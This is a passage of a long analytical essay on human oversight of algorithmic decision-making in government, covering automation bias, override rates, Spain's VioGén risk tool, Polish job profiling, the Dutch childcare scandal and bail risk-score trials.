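| Less trustworthy software | Mainly or only people; software helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people; software helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The walking test belongs in the left-hand column, because the law fixes the relevant fact, and a hardship payment belongs in the right-hand one. Green comes closest to the accuracy view in the bottom-left cell, where he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

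The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo for US state governments, also starts with whether to use AI at all. It warns that too many leaders accept claims of public benefit at face value and go straight to how to introduce the technology.

If an agency wants officials and software to share decisions, it must also show that the arrangement works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use it.

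Suppose an office takes 400 old claims whose right answers it knows, each of them an award or a refusal. The software alone gets 360 right, and caseworkers alone get 320. Caseworkers who see the software's recommendations correct 12 of its 40 mistakes but overturn 30 of its 360 right answers, so they finish with 342. That is 22 more than caseworkers get alone, but 18 fewer than the software gets alone. Green wants evidence that the software improves human decisions and that people can oversee it, and this office has evidence only of the improvement.

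The office might then repeat the trial, but have caseworkers record an initial judgment before they see the recommendation, a design Green considers promising. If they corrected 24 mistakes and overturned only eight right answers, they would finish with 376 right answers, more than the caseworkers or the software would get alone. After the launch, the office would still have to monitor the arrangement, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often against one racial group.

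In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and seeks approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a city department that wants surveillance technology to report on the technology's uses, effects and governance, and the city council discusses the report in public before accepting or rejecting the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend "notice and comment", the procedure in which American agencies publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them. This is a weaker check than council approval, because the agency itself makes the final decision after responding to the comments.

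### Who oversees the overseers

Green mainly doubts reviewers' ability. Johann Laux also doubts their motives, and extends the doubt to auditors and regulators. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because its constitution provides elections, courts and divided powers in case officials are incompetent or corrupt.

Laux derives six principles for AI oversight: justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. Some of them conflict. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a supplier. An office could rotate its auditors to prevent this, but each newcomer would know less about the system. Several reviewers may catch what one would miss, but groups can also amplify their members' errors.

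Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but cautions that a trial can only measure an outcome that people agree is good. People will agree more easily about avoiding deaths than about what makes a benefit decision fair.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, is more hopeful about individual reviewers. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 false assumptions. Two are about the technology: that it will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and machines interact, including the assumption that a supervised decision is not automated. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit the role.

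Poland's employment service shows that officials can have authority in name only. Between 2014 and 2019 it used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

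The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and appropriate intentions. It also asks employers to give them stable working conditions and enough time. An employer could satisfy most of this on paper even if its reviewers missed the system's errors. A trial like Green's would show whether they catch them.

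Good intentions may be the hardest thing to secure in a human overseer. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. A caseworker whose manager counts completed files is under similar pressure.

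### Homeland Security's surveillance towers

In the United States, whether a human reviews a decision now affects which safeguards apply. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess the effects of "high-impact" AI, train staff, let affected people appeal and give the public a way to comment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety.

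The Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for border and immigration enforcement, publishes an inventory of its AI systems. Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, writes in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the inventory includes several tools the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. According to Froude, the department says they are not high-impact because it does not fully rely on their output.

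One of these tools is a surveillance tower made by Anduril. It detects people, vehicles and animals near the border, identifies which are likely to be people, and alerts agents. The inventory's reason, as Froude quotes it, is that the software "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognise appears. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

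For this tool, Froude has the better argument. The memorandum says "a principal basis", which allows more than one, so an alert can qualify even if the agent's judgment is one too. The department can much more easily show that an alert is "not fully relied on" than that it is not a principal basis. Agents also review only what the tower flags, so if it misclassifies an injured person as an animal, an agent might never come.

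Froude also claims, more generally, that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. This is a weaker argument, because if any influence made an output a principal basis for a decision, an ordinary search engine could be high-impact. The department could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many deployments begin with an alert and how often agents find people where the tower raised no alert. The EDPS would start from the opposite presumption, that where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone.

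The towers also point to a gap in Green's proposal, which applies only when the stakes are high enough. An agency that decides for itself which tools qualify can avoid the report, the trial and the vote. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness.

### What approval leaves undone

Suppose the claim office wins approval with its better trial result of 94% accuracy and handles 50,000 claims a year. About 3,000 people a year will still get a wrong decision, and nobody can tell from the approved report who they are. Each of them needs someone who can reopen the file, as Catherine Taylor did when she lost her housing assistance. Green does not want to remove human reviewers, and an agency could add the individual right that Kaminski and Urban favour, but Green's proposal has little detail on how one person would get a mistake corrected.

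Michigan's experience suggests that human review can be worth having even in a very bad system. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, and it could take money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone reviewing the case. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of the fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole gap. A system whose accusations are still wrong 44% of the time after human review should have failed Green's first stage.

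Agencies may also write hollow justifications. Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors and researchers found the entries too thin to be useful or too technical for citizens. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom the city's register was supposed to inform. Yet filling in the entries can make officials review their systems and the risks, which earlier research called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

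De Troya and colleagues also worked with eight people from a municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices to map a welfare eligibility tool. They identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denials and people's inability to contest them. The group was very small, but the result supports letting outsiders question an agency over only giving them its report to read.

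Green's complaint that human reviewers make bad software look legitimate could also apply to a vote. A council might readily approve a harsh system for people with little political influence, such as migrants or benefit claimants, and the agency could then claim a democratic mandate. Red lines would help only if someone outside the agency drew them first, and Green does not settle who that should be.

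The evidence on human reviewers is also more mixed than it looked in 2022, when Green wrote that the vast majority of research showed that people could not do what oversight policies required of them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) largely agree with him and compare the reassuring use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing. But a large review of experiments that they cite found that combining people and AI lowered performance where the AI had been better than people to begin with, and raised it where it had not. This supports Green's demand for a trial in each setting more than his presumption that oversight will fail. That presumption could delay a useful tool in an office where officials know things that the software does not.

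## Do officials follow the machine too readily?

Green's doubts about human review depend largely on the claim that officials accept recommendations they should reject. People who make this claim often cite how rarely officials override their software, but low override rates mean little unless we also know how often the software is wrong, and on which cases.

### What an acceptance rate can show

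Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, each to award or refuse a benefit, and 50 of them are wrong. An official who follows 950 and overrides 50 has an acceptance rate of 95%, but how many of her final decisions are wrong depends on which 50 she overrides.

| Her 50 overrides | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong recommendations | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
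| Half on wrong, half on right | 25 | 25 | 950 |
| All on right recommendations | 50 | 50 | 900 |

The program alone would have made 950 correct decisions. An official with the same acceptance rate could therefore be correcting every mistake, making no difference overall, or doing harm.

An acceptance rate is more informative when the program errs more often than officials override it. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the official overrides only 50, she accepts at least 150 wrong ones. Accepting them counts as overreliance only if she could have known they were wrong.

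### VioGén

The best-known 95% figure comes from VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Spain introduced it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, police had used it to assess more than 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's current police protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

An officer fills in a form using the woman's answers and, where possible, witnesses, documents and police databases. The 2019 version had 35 questions, such as whether the man had used a weapon, whether his threats had escalated in the past six months, and whether she had told him she wanted to leave. The program gives each answer a weight and converts the total into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women at the lower levels mostly get follow-up calls, while those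 at the higher levels get patrols near their homes and, in extreme cases, round-the-clock protection.

The levels reflect the resources available as well as predictions. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas carried out without access to the police data, describes how the designers chose the cut-offs for an earlier version. They wanted few dangerous cases to fall below the first cut-off, but they also wanted the number of women at each level to fit the resources available to protect them.

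Officers may raise the level the program assigns but not lower it. Eticas attributes the finding that they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases to a 2014 study, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also cites a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for a 2024 investigation, which The Star republished. The rate may have stayed the same for a decade, or people may have kept repeating the old figure. The figure overstates how often officers agree with the program, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has to accept it.

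The investigation describes the case of Lobna Hemid. In January 2022, near Madrid, her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. She obtained a restraining order, but family and friends said he largely ignored it. He killed her seven weeks after the assault.

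A judge who relies on the same form is not an independent second check. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her.

### The 55 of 98 homicides

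Current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and the Times's investigation, and police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The Interior Ministry would not disclose their risk levels, so the Times used reports by a judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, which gave the levels of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

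The ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. The two lowest levels also held between 87% and 94% of active cases in the annual figures that Eticas reproduces for 2015 to 2021. If the levels had no connection with homicide, we would expect roughly nine in ten of the women killed to have come from those two levels. The comparison is crude, because the periods differ and a woman's level changes over time, but it suggests that VioGén identifies some of the women in most danger and misses many others.

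None of this shows how many of the 55 an officer should have caught. A low rating is only an estimate of the chance of further harm, and about 14% of women rated low risk report being harmed again, so an officer who accepts 100 such ratings has not necessarily made 14 mistakes. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by VioGén's own team put the program's accuracy between 0.658 and 0.8, measured by the area under the curve. This means that if one woman is attacked again and another is not, the program gives the first the higher score roughly 66 to 80 times in 100. That is useful for setting priorities but leaves plenty of room for error.

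In Hemid's case, much of the failure seems to have come before the program produced its rating. Her neighbours and administrators at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that police had not interviewed them. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Both the program and the police therefore had little information, which left the police with little reason to doubt the rating.

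Researchers could test whether officers raise the right cases by having specialists assess a random sample of reports without seeing VioGén's result, then comparing the specialists' levels with the officers' final ones. Counting later attacks would not work, because a woman whose level officers raise gets more protection, which may prevent the attack.

### VioGén 2

In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the software would no longer be able to rate a woman as facing no risk, and that officers would have to enter more information. According to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, the new software had been in use since October 2024 and the protocol took effect in mid-2025.

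The protocol removes the old bottom level and leaves four, from low to extreme. The Interior Ministry says the old level was misleading, since some women assigned to it later suffered serious attacks. A different label may make officers less complacent, but it gives them no new information about the woman they are assessing. The rules on evidence seem more useful. Officers should check the woman's account against other sources and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum, and they have up to 72 hours to redo the form before the final version goes to the court.

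Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. In practice, officers can still disagree only by raising the level, and they do so after seeing the system's result. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences people's decisions, told the Times that people should state their own decision before seeing the machine's. That would also allow the finer measurement of reliance that Raees and Papangelis describe.

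### Polish job centres

The Polish program for sorting jobseekers, which the EDPS criticised for giving advisers authority in name only, is stronger evidence of overreliance. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that staff overrode the program in just under one case in 100. Unlike VioGén's officers, the staff used a tool that independent researchers found to be badly made.

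Staff interviewed each jobseeker with a computer-based questionnaire. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers. According to GISWatch, a civil society publication on technology and rights, the program scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category, or profile. About 2% of jobseekers were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

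Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the program fell short of basic methodological standards. The data were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions instead of their analysis. Staff overrode fewer than 1% of profiles, so if even 5% were wrong, staff must have left more than 4% of people with the wrong profile. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, called for jobseekers to have a right to appeal against the result.

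However, staff did not necessarily trust the program. Like the EDPS, AlgorithmWatch points to lack of time and fear of supervisors as reasons for following it. The labour ministry had described the tool as advisory, but it also wanted offices to make more uniform decisions, and each override made them less uniform. Polish profiling is therefore probably a case of overreliance without much automation bias, and telling staff to be more sceptical would have done little to reduce it.

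### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its predictors, to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Employees then examined the selected claims by hand and could ask the parents for more information. The authorities still wrongly accused many families of fraud, often families with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

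The human check plainly failed to protect these families, but it is less clear that officials deferred to the algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. An official who already suspected people with foreign names could have reached the same decision without the algorithm. The authorities had also applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole allowance over a minor paperwork error, so an official who ignored the risk score could still have ruined a family by applying the law that way.

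### The first experiments on automation bias

Experiments can separate these causes because the researcher knows when the machine is wrong. In the classic study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task that included monitoring instruments. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments, which were always correct.

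When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though the instruments contradicted it. Officials can make the same errors of omission and commission. The experiment showed that a good aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses, but the participants were students using a simulator, not experienced pilots or caseworkers.

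### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested the question with a public decision. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to end the contract of one of three teachers. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Half the participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

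The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how many participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Study | Participants | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
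| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two studies, the differences were small enough to be chance. In the third, conducted just after the childcare scandal brought down the government, civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was again small enough to be chance, which suggests that the scandal had made the others wary.

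These results count against the idea that people give special authority to a number because a computer produced it. They are weaker evidence about the sign-off office. Participants saw the contradictory evidence beside the score, whereas a caseworker may have to search 200 pages for it. They also made only one decision, with no queue and no manager waiting. The task had no right answer, and if the score really was 95% accurate, the large majority who ignored it may have relied on it too little.

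### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second Dutch study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typically Dutch surname. For others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name and 12.3% dismissed El Amrani.

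Most of the gap came from human advice, although this finding is often read as a warning about algorithms. The shares were 6.2% and 12.9% when consultants had produced the score, and 10.6% and 11.6% when an algorithm had. The numbers are too small to show that the two kinds of advice differ in this respect, and the combined result only just reached statistical significance, on a test for an effect in only one direction.

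The civil servants in the third study showed the opposite pattern, dismissing 8.3% of the teachers with Dutch names and 5.0% of those with the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but accept that some may have given the answers they thought looked best.

Evidence from American courts is more worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a study of Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In online experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it was high for a black defendant or low for a white one. An overall override rate can hide this pattern. A welfare office that overrides 5% of recommendations should also check whether the overrides help some groups of claimants and hurt others.

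### Judges who ignore the score

American judges do not seem to defer much to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time. The judges would surely have made some of those decisions without the recommendations. Researchers have also found frequent overrides elsewhere in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest overreliance.

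They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the recommendations became less influential over time. Kentucky's scores also lost influence. Judges released more defendants immediately after the state made the scores mandatory in 2011, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. These cases suggest that familiarity doesn't always lead to deference. Whether the judges were right to override is a separate question (see "Do human overrides improve decisions?").

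Findings about judges may apply poorly to clerks in a Polish job centre, and vice versa, because the two differ in ways that probably matter more than the software does. A judge hears from lawyers on both sides, one of whom usually has a reason to attack the recommendation. She has high status and long experience of deciding without a score, and no supervisor asks her to explain each decision that departs from the score.

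### Language models

A language model gives an official a fluent argument instead of a number, which may make a mistake harder to notice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

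The trial had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Diagnosing written cases, as the doctors did, also differs from deciding claims, as caseworkers do. But the result is a reason for any office to be wary of relying on a training course. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial, which benefits most people but gives reviewers less practice at spotting the mistakes that remain.

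### Why good automation makes checking harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave the rest to people. The operator must watch a system that usually works and take over when it fails, often in the most difficult conditions. Bainbridge also noted that a person cannot properly check decisions that a computer makes faster, or with more information, than the person can handle.

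People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Rarity itself also makes errors easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. An official who checks a program that is right 99% of the time is in a similar position, though reading a file is a different skill from scanning an image.

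Operators also lose skills they do not use. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, these doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

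VioGén may have a similar effect. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, told the Times that investigations used to depend on an officer's experience and that VioGén now organises and guides them. He sees this as an advantage when a young officer meets a victim late at night. But the same officer may never learn to assess a case without the form, and the protocol relies on officers to notice when the risk rating is too low.

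### Caseload and the cost of disagreeing

Checking a recommendation takes longer than following it. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases of gender violence arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas cited research suggesting that officers relied more on VioGén's automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, but it had no data on how this affected women's protection.

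Overriding the program can also create work for other people. Under the 2025 protocol, each VioGén level carries compulsory protective measures. An officer who raises a woman's risk level from medium to high therefore commits colleagues to extra duties, and if the unit lacks the staff, someone must notify a superior and record the problem. An officer who accepts the program's result can also cite it, rather than only her own judgment, if the woman is later attacked.

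An official who follows the machine for these reasons may know it is unreliable. This is one reason laboratory studies can find little automation bias while an office accepts 99% of its software's recommendations.

### Training, time and planted errors

Training seems to help most when it shows people that the system fails. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this correlation does not prove that the warning improved their choices.

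Experience of failure may work better than a written warning. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses during training later checked it more carefully than those who had only been told that it could fail, but still did not check everything they should have.

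The evidence on responsibility is mixed. In a follow-up to their 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors. Kupfer and colleagues only reminded people in the instructions that they were responsible. Expecting to answer for one's accuracy may change behaviour when such a reminder does not. Officials who are held accountable only for their speed, or only for their overrides, are likely to defer to the machine more.

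More time can also help. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong prediction when they had longer to consider it. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so we cannot infer from the experiment how many minutes a disability claim needs. In Poland, more time would not have been enough while staff still feared their supervisors.

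Airport security offers a model for testing reviewers on the job. Screening machines insert images of weapons into real X-rays of luggage, then show the screener whether she spotted them. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards. A claims office could similarly plant recommendations it knows to be wrong, although the method may not carry over from images to files.

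Planted errors would also help the office interpret an override rate as low as three in 2,000. Suppose the office adds 40 wrong recommendations to that official's queue and she catches six, or 15%. If she spots real errors at the same rate, and her three changes were correct, the 2,000 recommendations contained about 20 errors and she let 17 through. If she instead catches 36 of the 40, there were probably only three or four real errors, and she caught nearly all of them.

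An estimate based on three changes is very rough. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. A refusal that gets the claimant's name wrong would test much less than one that overlooks a physiotherapist's report on page 140. The office would also need a reliable way to stop every planted refusal before it reached a claimant.

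## Do human overrides improve decisions?

American judges often override risk scores, so overriding them in the wrong cases is a bigger concern than deferring to them. The same concern applies to any office that relies on officials to correct its software. Whether the corrections help depends on how many of the corrected recommendations were wrong.

### When an override pays

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, each to award or refuse a benefit, and 100 of them are wrong. An official overrides 300 and corrects 50 of the wrong ones. Her other 250 overrides turn right answers into wrong ones, and 50 wrong recommendations stand. The office therefore makes 300 errors, compared with 100 if she had followed every recommendation.

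This official does better than chance, since 300 overrides picked at random would have caught only about 30 mistakes. But when there are two possible outcomes and both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding a wrong recommendation removes one error and overriding a right one adds one, so overrides help only if more than half of them are of wrong recommendations. The official has to find a group of claims on which the program is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong on only a tenth of claims overall. Such groups become harder to find as the program improves.

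The threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a wrongful refusal again does ten times as much harm as a wrongful award, changing refusals to awards reduces total harm as long as more than one in 11 of those refusals was wrong, whereas changing awards to refusals reduces it only if more than ten in 11 of those awards were wrong. If all 300 of the official's overrides changed refusals to awards, she tripled the number of errors but still reduced total harm. Counting each wrongful award as one unit of harm, she prevented 500 units by stopping 50 wrongful refusals and caused 250 by making 250 wrongful awards.

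Some researchers compare the decisions of officials who see a recommendation with those of officials who do not, while others compare officials' decisions with the recommendation itself.

### Two trials of a bail score

The best evidence on the first comparison comes from randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. A local formula turns the points into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

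In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly assigned whether the judge saw the assessment in each case. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Random assignment avoids much of the selective labels problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without cash bail. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 250 would offend if released this way. If 150 people released this way offend in the group without the assessment and 140 in the group with it, the judge must have released ten fewer likely offenders in the second group. The researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's errors without knowing the 250, which they cannot observe.

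The estimates were fairly precise and showed no significant change for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also showed no clear ability to pick the right recommendations to override.

One reason is that the assessment changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed 70% of recommendations, but that is the rate of agreement without the assessment.) Another reason is that the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and more often wrong, so following them more closely was unlikely to help. The data were also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

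An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. It found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The second trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from written information, without hearing from the defendant or the lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they chose to look up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 of these cases.

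| | Agreement without seeing the assessment | Agreement after seeing it | Which was harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | The recommendations |
| Utah | About 42% | About 48% | The judges |

Seeing the assessment raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both places. The Dane County judge became harsher where the assessment recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release, so the share of cases in which the judge required cash bail stayed at about a quarter. The Utah judges became more lenient overall. Among defendants for whom the assessment would recommend release without bail, they released only about a fifth when they did not see it and 28% when they did.

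The Utah judges departed from the formula for a somewhat riskier group of people. In the group without the assessment, police rearrested 14.0% of the people who had to post bail although the formula favoured release, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the formula would have released. Still, 86% of that riskier group had no new arrests for two years. Bail may have prevented some offences, so these figures don't show how many of the decisions were mistakes.

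Whether the assessment helped in Utah depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Decisions made with the assessment were more lenient, so they looked better as Imai and colleagues gave more weight to that harm.

They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant would do without bail. Some defendants would behave well and others would offend whether or not bail was set. Bail changes only what the rest do, and it may push some of them towards crime. A judge who overrides a high score because bail would change nothing may therefore be right even if the score is accurate.

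### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes the second comparison, between judges and the algorithm alone, using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

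A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which is a difference in values, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the city had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York, and extrapolating from the judges who released the most people.

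On average, the released defendants missed court or faced a new arrest 2.4 percentage points more often than they would have under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

This last result can occur if judges rely on misleading cues about risk. About 15.9% of the defendants they released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone, which implies that the jailed defendants were lower-risk on average than the released ones. The estimates are imprecise, and the two groups may have been about equally risky, but even then the judges' choices of whom to release would not have lowered the misconduct rate.

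The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half. The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and the two groups had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges, but no other background clearly mattered.

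The stronger and weaker judges used the facts behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were much more likely to detain people who had an address in another state or no telephone number, although neither fact did much to predict their risk. They gave less weight to warnings in the report that did help to predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones placed more importance on race and other demographic factors, while the stronger ones placed more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

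The weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been charged with a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no such reaction.

Angelova and colleagues describe this part of their work as suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to reliably identify the top 10%, so a court could not use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

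Some of the stronger judges' success may have another explanation. They more often ordered drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges more often set money bail. If treatment kept some defendants out of trouble, the stronger judges did better partly by changing what defendants did and only partly by predicting it. Similarly, a benefit official who has doubts about a file can arrange a medical examination instead of replacing one guess with another.

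### Overrides that serve another purpose

Bail decisions in that city are fairly easy to evaluate because the judges had one legal aim, but sentencing judges have several. Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s so that courts could keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison. Those who barely qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges granted the alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the system recommended it.

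Overall, the share of nonviolent offenders behind bars did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. How judges treated young defendants partly explains this. Young defendants get high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of future crime, but judges have long seen youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

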